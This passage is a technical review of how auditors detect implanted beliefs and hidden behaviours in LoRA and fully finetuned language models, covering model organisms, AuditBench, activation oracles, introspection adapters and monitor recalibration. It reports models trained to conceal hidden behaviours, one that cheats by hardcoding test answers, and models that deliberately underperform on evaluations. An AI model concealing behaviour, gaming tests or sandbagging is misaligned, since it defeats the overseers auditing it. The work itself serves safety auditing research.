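To separate the effect of how a model was trained from the effect of how strongly it shows a behavior, researchers have to compare models that show the behavior equally strongly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. An earlier version, presented at ICML 2026, had 54. The researchers fully finetuned all 61, so the study doesn't compare full finetuning with LoRA, but it shows how much the readings can vary when the finetuning method stays the same.

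The models had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Szablewski and colleagues implanted each quirk in several ways:

- training on synthetic documents;
- training on example conversations;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other;
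- adding the quirk to a small share of the data in OLMo's original DPO stage, which they call integrated DPO.

They ran the first three both with and without unrelated data, at a ratio of 1:1, which makes seven training methods in total.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most models' rates ended up within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO model's. The researchers then tried to identify the quirk from activation differences, using steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

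Integrated DPO usually produced one of the two hardest models to read with oracles or steering, but the ranking of the other training methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. When Szablewski and colleagues regenerated the training data for the submarine quirk with a different procedure, the new models were generally harder to read, although they mentioned submarines about as often as the original models.

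The order of the training data mattered much less. Three orderings gave similar probe readings for almost every method, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the large gaps. But the researchers repeated the training only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in most of the models anyway.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, training a model from one family on the answers of a model from the other. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. They suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to find, whereas a distilled model learns from ordinary-looking answers without seeing that style. If that is right, much of what these methods detect comes from how the data were written.

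### Two different results for mixing

Mixing in unrelated data had a much less consistent effect here than in the earlier mixing experiment. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, it made activation oracles clearly less accurate in two, clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens results tended to show weaker traces with mixing, but many were too close to noise to use.

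The earlier study kept the number of synthetic documents the same and let the strength of the belief vary, whereas Szablewski and colleagues let the amount of training vary and kept the behavior about the same. For the cake quirk in OLMo, the DPO run with mixing used 13,504 examples, roughly half of them about cakes, while the run without mixing used 2,688. The mixed run had about 2.5 times as many examples of the quirk, which may have restored some of the trace that the unrelated data removed.

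There are other possible reasons. The synthetic-document cake models were trained on fewer than 1,000 documents, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study, and may not have overfitted in the same way. They also stated the false claims in only about a quarter of their relevant answers. The runs without synthetic documents took their unrelated data from a set in which about 36% of the examples were duplicates, so that data was less varied than intended.

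Researchers can compare LoRA with full finetuning by training both on the same number of documents or to the same strength of belief, and the results could easily differ. The first comparison shows what a given training recipe produces in practice, while the second is a better test of whether the method itself changes how the belief looks in activations.

### Why one learning rate can be unfair

It might seem fair to give LoRA and full finetuning the same learning rate, but the same rate doesn't produce the same change in the model. With a common type of optimizer, full finetuning changes each entry of a weight matrix by about η in the first step. LoRA changes the entries of *B* by about η, and these affect the full matrix only after multiplication by *A*. Suppose the rank and α are both 64 and a typical entry of *A* is 1/64, with random signs. Each entry of the full matrix then changes by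 about

$$\eta\times\frac{\sqrt{64}}{64} = \frac{\eta}{8}$$

This shows why the two methods may need different learning rates. It doesn't mean that LoRA learns one-eighth as fast, because it covers only the first step and LoRA's change is concentrated in fewer directions.

*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compares full finetuning with rank-8 LoRA on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Xia finetuned CLIP to classify either satellite images or breeds of cats and dogs, using both methods at the same four learning rates, with five random seeds for each combination (80 runs in total). Xia also measured each finetuned model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a general set of images of everyday objects and animals that it hadn't been finetuned on. The original model's accuracy was 60.2%.

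The table shows the results for the models trained on cats and dogs.

| | Full finetuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on breeds, averaged over the four rates | 88.9% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy on breeds at the best rate | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Best of the four rates | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy at that rate | 5.0% | 51.9% |

At its best learning rate, LoRA learned the task slightly better than full finetuning did. That was the highest rate Xia tried, so an even higher one might have suited LoRA better. LoRA's average was much worse than full finetuning's, mostly because LoRA reached only 19.1% at the lowest rate, 0.000001.

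A probe experiment at the lowest rate would be misleading. If a model finetuned with LoRA had barely learned a false fact, a truth probe would still classify the fact as false, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that LoRA prevents probes from detecting learned beliefs.

The learning rate can reverse the direction of an internal change. On satellite images, full finetuning made the model spread its attention slightly more evenly over the image at the lowest rate and less evenly at the highest. LoRA made attention more even at all four rates. Whether the two methods changed attention in the same direction therefore depended on the learning rate.

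Xia instead argues for comparing methods at matched learning rates, so that the size of the update isn't mistaken for an effect of the method. That's a reasonable concern, but equal rates don't give equal updates. Xia's results at each method's best rate are more informative, because the models had learned the task about equally well and still differed greatly on CIFAR-100. Tuning the rates separately therefore didn't hide the difference between the methods. The difference may be larger or smaller in language models. The adapters also covered only the attention matrices, while full finetuning changed the whole image encoder.

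### Designing a fair comparison

A fair experiment would start every run from the same chat model and train on the same documents in the same order, with the same marker and share of web text. It would include full finetuning and LoRA at ranks such as 1, 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on every attention and feedforward matrix in each layer. Keeping α fixed across ranks would avoid the problem in the LogitTrace experiment.

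The false facts should range from plausible to absurd, because plausibility strongly affects how well training implants a belief. The same runs should implant true facts too, to control for traces left by the training itself. The researchers should repeat the main comparison without web text in the training data, in case one method overfits more than the other when the data are narrow.

Each method and rank needs its own search for a good learning rate. The researchers should choose the rate using behavioral tests or predictions on unseen documents, never the probe results. Otherwise they could pick whichever rate gives the result they expect. They should also report the probe results at neighboring rates. If a small change in the rate alters the probe readings as much as switching methods does, the difference between methods isn't very meaningful.

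During training, they would save the model at regular intervals and measure both its behavior and its probe readings. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Documents seen | LoRA: belief in behavioral tests | LoRA: probe's implanted belief rate | Full: belief in behavioral tests | Full: probe's implanted belief rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
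| 20,000 | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |

In this invented example, the probe finds more implanted beliefs with full finetuning after any given number of documents, because full finetuning implants the beliefs faster. The method makes no further difference to the probe's detection rate. With both methods, the probe finds 50% of the beliefs when the models act on the false facts 60% of the time, and 70% when they do so 80% of the time.

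Matching models by behavioral score has weaknesses. Two models might give the same answers to simple questions while one abandons the false fact as soon as someone challenges it, so the score should include challenges and indirect uses of the fact. A method that needs more training to reach the same score may also do more damage to the model's other knowledge. The researchers should therefore also report results for models trained on equal numbers of documents, along with the models' accuracy on unrelated facts.

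They would then apply a frozen, a refitted and an adversarial probe to each saved model. If results differ between methods only on the frozen probe, the methods have probably changed how the model represents truth in general, and the belief itself may be equally detectable under each method. If results also differ on the refitted probe at the same strength of belief, that would be better evidence that the method affects how the model represents the false claims. The adversarial probe would test whether one method makes the false claims easier to distinguish from genuine knowledge.

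The number of facts matters more than the number of test questions, because forty questions about cakes all depend on the same implanted belief. Suppose the difference between the methods varies from fact to fact with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With three facts, as in the direct comparison described earlier, a 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend about 37 points either way, compared with about 6 points for 24 facts. Researchers also need to run each condition with several random seeds to check whether the difference between methods is larger than the difference between runs of the same method.

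This comparison needn't take much compute. Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 facts at once in an 8-billion-parameter model. Doing the same with full finetuning and four LoRA ranks, using three seeds for each, would take 15 training runs, plus about 20 to choose among four learning rates for each condition. Facts implanted together could interfere with one another, particularly at rank 1, and would share any trace left by the training run itself. Training a few more models on only one false fact each would show whether implanting facts together changes the result.

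## How should an auditor of a finetuned model use these results?

An auditor may have only the finetuned model, both the finetuned and original models, or the original model and a separate adapter file. What the auditor can measure depends on which of these they have. Researchers have tested most auditing tools on LoRA models, so anyone auditing a fully finetuned model needs to check a tool's error rate on such models before relying on it.

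### The finetuned model alone

An auditor who has only the finetuned model can question it, read its activations and fit a new truth probe on ordinary facts. But the auditor can only probe claims they think to test, and can't compare the results with readings from before finetuning.

Finding a behavior or belief that nobody has named requires more open-ended tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tools work. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained some models on synthetic documents that described it and others on example conversations that showed it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with supervised finetuning (SFT) on replies that revealed nothing or with KTO, which also penalizes replies that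 confess. The combinations gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the average change in its success rate when it also had one of five tools that used the model's activations.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confessing | Effect of activation-based tools |
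|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | SFT | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | SFT | Little change, at about 34% |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | KTO | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

In the best tool, a helper model wrote many openings for documents, and the audited model continued them as plain text, without the usual chat format. This tool didn't use activations, and it raised the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. For models trained on synthetic documents, the agent succeeded with it 86.6% of the time after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, probably because continuing documents resembles their training. An auditor who suspects that someone implanted a belief with synthetic documents should therefore try this tool before using a probe.

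Activation-based tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder detected features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted every behavior with rank-64 LoRA, so their results can't show whether full finetuning makes a model harder to audit. The differences in the table come from the training data and from training the models not to confess.

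Activation oracles can sometimes recover newly learned facts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on the original models' activations, then applied them to copies finetuned on biographies of 100 invented people. Each prompt to the copies contained only "My name is" and a person's name, and the oracles answered questions about that person, such as their favorite food. For the open-weight models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models with no oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

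*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can appear to read a model's knowledge when it is only reconstructing the input text and answering from that. The biography test largely avoids this problem because the input contains only a name. However, the low scores may partly reflect weak learning in the finetuned models. These models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes/no questions. Karvonen and colleagues don't compare LoRA with full finetuning in these tests.

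Failing to find anything is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing to hide. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models (synthetic documents and SFT) and 22.2% on the hardest (example conversations and KTO). Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and would recognize a correct guess. If the agent's success rate is *s*, the probability after an unsuccessful audit is

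$$\frac{0.5(1-s)}{0.5(1-s)+0.5} = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

This is 33% at the higher success rate and 44% at the lower one, where the audit should barely change the auditor's belief.

### The finetuned and original models

An auditor who also has the original model can compare probe readings before and after finetuning, test a frozen probe on both models, and check whether the finetuned model has become more credulous in general.

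The auditor can also often tell how the developer trained the model by subtracting the original weights from the finetuned ones. If the developer merged a rank-16 adapter into the weights, each matrix of differences has at most 16 sizable singular values, plus small ones from rounding errors. A full update usually has hundreds of sizable values. Several adapters merged one after another can also have a higher combined rank, so the test isn't perfect, but it helps the auditor choose a calibration set that matches the training method.

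The direct comparison on false facts showed that activation differences can reveal the topic of training with either method. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles activation differences from six models trained on a mixture of harmful advice and ordinary chat. The agent that read the oracles' answers averaged about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the advice. The Activation Difference Lens did about as well, but it needed around 100 trial answers to set the steering strength, while the oracle used one fixed question.

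Finding no trace doesn't rule out a new belief, since mixing ordinary text into the training data can weaken the trace. A false belief that the original model already held may also be absent from the difference between the original and finetuned models, because subtraction removes whatever they share.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed a method called diff interpretation tuning. It trains an adapter that makes a finetuned model describe what finetuning changed. Their main experiment had four steps:

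1. They chose one question, "What topic were you trained on?", and 4,760 topics.
2. For each topic, they used rank-1 LoRA to train a copy of the original model to mention the topic, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. For other messages, they penalized the copy for departing from the original model's answers.
3. They froze 4,660 of these copies and trained one new rank-16 adapter to work with all of them. In each training step, they added the new adapter to a copy, asked the question, and adjusted only the new adapter to make the correct topic more probable.
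4. They added the finished adapter to the remaining 100 copies and asked the same question, without the secret code.

If Δ*W*ᵢ is the weight change in copy *i*, *q* is the question and *y*ᵢ is the correct topic, the third step chooses *A* and *B* to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P\big(y_i \mid q;\; W_0+\Delta W_i+BA\big)$$

This leaves out the scaling constant α/*r*. The formula doesn't require Δ*W*ᵢ to have a low rank, so an auditor can add the same adapter to a fully finetuned model.

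A language model graded the similarity between the reported and actual topics from 1 to 5. In Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. Another model guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions, and averaged 1.38 without the secret code and 4.73 with it. The adapter did about as well as an investigator that already had the code.

In a second experiment, on new knowledge, Goel and colleagues trained each copy on 100 invented news stories about the same event, without the headline, then trained an adapter to make the copies state the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. Much of this knowledge was easy to obtain without the adapter, since asking a copy to write a news story and summarizing the result scored 3.65 and 4.11. This task is closer to detecting an implanted belief, but the researchers didn't test whether the copies treated the events as real.

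An adapter trained for one task was almost useless for the other. In Qwen, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret codes, the adapters recovered none of the 100 test codes in any of the five models. So if an adapter fails to report something, it may be only because its training didn't cover that kind of change.

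They also applied the topic adapters to models finetuned at higher ranks and to fully finetuned models.

| How the audited models learned the topic | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| LoRA, ranks 2 to 64 | 4.54 to 4.79 | 4.80 to 4.88 |
| Full finetuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |

On the fully finetuned Qwen models, the adapter often either worked well or failed completely, which the low average doesn't show. It got the highest score on 31% of these models and the lowest on 43%.

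The learning rate was 0.00001 for full finetuning and 0.001 for LoRA, and the fully finetuned models may have learned the behavior less firmly. When Goel and colleagues included the secret code and asked directly about the topic, Qwen scored 3.28 with rank-1 LoRA but 1.88 with full finetuning. But with the code and 20 ordinary questions, the fully finetuned models revealed the topic almost as clearly (4.53, compared with 4.73 for LoRA). Weaker learning therefore probably explains only part of the adapter's poor result.

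Training the adapter on fully finetuned copies might help, because it had been trained only on rank-1 changes, but this would require a lot of storage. A full weight change for a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so 4,660 of them would take about 37 terabytes. Fewer copies might be enough, since an adapter trained on only 582 LoRA models already scored 4.49.

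*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B, using more varied behaviors and adding a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool the paper lists. The advantage may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper model.

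The adapters also often produce false positives, in which the audited model reports a behavior from the adapter's training set that the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperformed on evaluations. With the adapter, these models reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models trained to have other behaviors did so in 15.8% of theirs. If those rates held for a new model, one such report would only about double the odds that it underperforms on purpose.

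Unlike subtraction, this approach can sometimes reveal a behavior that the original model already had. When Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a model that already had a hidden behavior, the model reported the behavior in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behavior came from later finetuning. They don't give separate results for LoRA and full finetuning.

### The original model and a separate adapter

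Developers often publish a LoRA adapter as a separate file that users load onto the original model. An auditor who has this file can turn the finetuning on and off and see exactly which weights it changed.

A separate adapter file gives the auditor little information that a merged model wouldn't. If the developer had merged the adapter, the auditor could still recover the product *BA*, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the base model's weights. The auditor couldn't recover *A* and *B* themselves, because (*BR*)(*R*⁻¹*A*) is the same product for any invertible *r* by *r* matrix *R*, but the product is enough to determine what the adapter does.

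Because the update has low rank, an auditor can practically test its components one at a time, much as Shuttleworth and colleagues did when they weakened intruder dimensions. Suppose finetuning raises the probe's score for the false cake claim from −2 to 1, before σ is applied, and one component of the adapter accounts for most of the increase. The auditor removes that component and runs the model again. If the score falls to −2 and the model answers 350°F, the component is probably important to the belief. If the score falls but the model still answers 450°F, the probe may have been detecting a trace left by the training run, or the model may also store the belief elsewhere.

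An auditor could do the same with a full update after subtracting the original weights from the finetuned ones. That would be harder if the belief depended on hundreds of weak components, because removing any one of them might have no visible effect.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, designed an introspection adapter for cases where the finetuning adapter is separate. In the standard design, the introspection adapter in each layer receives only the layer's input, *x*. Theirs receives the output of the original weights, *W*₀*x*, and the output of the finetuning adapter, Δ*h*, as two separate inputs:

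$$h = W_0x + B\begin{bmatrix}A_1\,\text{LN}(W_0x)\\ A_2\,\text{LN}(\Delta h)\end{bmatrix}$$

LN rescales each vector, so the second input isn't tiny just because finetuning made only a small change.

The new design was tested on 213 publicly available models that other people had finetuned with adapters, often for purposes unrelated to safety. The test measured how finetuning had changed each model's responses to 1,523 harmful requests, and the design's own adapter was trained to report whether the model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The new design generally did better than the standard one, including on models and categories left out of training. However, its final judgment depended mainly on the output of the original weights in late layers, so it doesn't come directly from the finetuning adapter alone.

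The same design could in principle work for full finetuning, with Δ*h* computed as (*W*′ − *W*₀)*x*, where *W*′ is the finetuned matrix. This would require a second full-size multiplication for every matrix. Yoshida and colleagues tested the design only on adapters.

A separate adapter can also provide an unusually strong negative result. If the adapter adds almost nothing in any layer while the model reads a text, the finetuned model must process that text almost exactly as the original does. But this applies only to the text tested, and the models with secret codes behaved normally until the right code appeared.

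### Recalibrating a monitor for full finetuning

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a random forest monitor for harmful behavior on LoRA models, and it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints from full finetuning. An auditor who uses a monitor this way should expect to miss about 22 of every 100 such checkpoints.

The table adds 100 safe checkpoints and uses the published error rates, rounded to whole checkpoints.

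| | LoRA, 6% threshold | Full finetuning, 6% threshold | Full finetuning, 3.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints caught | 98 | 78 | 91 |
| Dangerous checkpoints missed | 2 | 22 | 9 |
| False alarms on safe checkpoints | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of checkpoints without an alarm that are dangerous | 2% | 18% | 8% |

An auditor can still trust an alarm after full finetuning, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The auditor wouldn't discover this from the monitor's output alone, because the checkpoints it misses look like safe ones.

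To discover the problem, the auditor needs fully finetuned checkpoints that behavioral tests have already shown to be dangerous. If the monitor misses 22% of them, the probability that it misses at least one of *n* independent examples is

$$1-0.78^n$$

The probability of missing at least one example is 71% for five examples and 92% for ten. With the LoRA miss rate of 1.8%, it would be only 17% for ten. A small test can therefore give a useful warning, although it can't measure the miss rate precisely.

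Choosing a new threshold takes more examples. A simple approach is to set it just below the lowest prediction for the *n* known dangerous checkpoints. If the next dangerous checkpoint comes from the same population, the chance that its prediction is lower than all of theirs is 1/(*n* + 1). That is 5% with nineteen examples and 10% with nine, but 20% with four, which is hardly better than the uncorrected monitor. The auditor also needs known safe checkpoints to see how many false alarms the lower threshold causes.

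More LoRA examples would help the auditor estimate the threshold for LoRA more precisely, but the monitor would still miss about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints from full finetuning. For auditing a fully finetuned model, nine examples from full finetuning could be more useful than hundreds from LoRA.

The examples should come from different training runs and datasets. Ten checkpoints from one run can share an error, so they provide much less information than ten checkpoints from independent runs.

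The auditor may not need to rebuild the whole monitor. When Nghiem and colleagues added the full finetuning runs to their calibration data, the main direction of movement rotated by only 8.5°. The auditor can probably keep the seven trait directions and adjust only the threshold, or the formula that converts trait shifts into a predicted misalignment rate. Adjusting only the threshold would take much less work than repeating the original calibration, which used 156 behaviorally scored checkpoints per model.

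A truth probe needs the same kind of check, although the 22% miss rate doesn't apply to it. The auditor could use the developer's training method to implant some known false and true facts in the same original model, confirm with behavioral tests that the model learned them, and choose the probe's threshold from the results.

### The case for and against narrow model organisms

Model organisms may make detection tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow finetuning may change a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a problem that emerges from ordinary training could be more spread out. Karvonen and colleagues raise the same concern about their own tests. The AuditBench results partly support this concern, since activation-based tools helped clearly only with the easiest group of models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, activation oracles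 also did much worse on models that had learned the same quirks by distillation.

The argument for testing on model organisms is that the researcher knows the right answer. Goel and colleagues point out that it's much easier to create a model with a known change than to work out what changed in an unfamiliar one. Without a known answer, an auditor can't calculate a miss rate or recalibrate a monitor. Automated tests can also be repeated on the same model organism, while human investigators can't audit it again once they know the answer.

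The two views are compatible if auditors interpret success and failure differently. If a tool can't find a belief deliberately implanted in a narrowly trained model, a clean result from it on a commercial model probably isn't reassuring. Even if it can, the test was easy, so its success rate is better treated as an optimistic estimate.

Researchers can also make the organisms harder to audit. Karvonen and colleagues trained two of their sets of secret-keeping models on data that was 90% ordinary chat, to reduce the traces of narrow training. Yoshida and colleagues measured possibly unintended side effects in public models, which gave them a known answer without implanting a behavior. However, AuditBench and this public collection both consist of adapter-trained models. The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* are fully finetuned, but they have only about 1 billion parameters, so they are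 an uncertain guide to auditing a much larger model.
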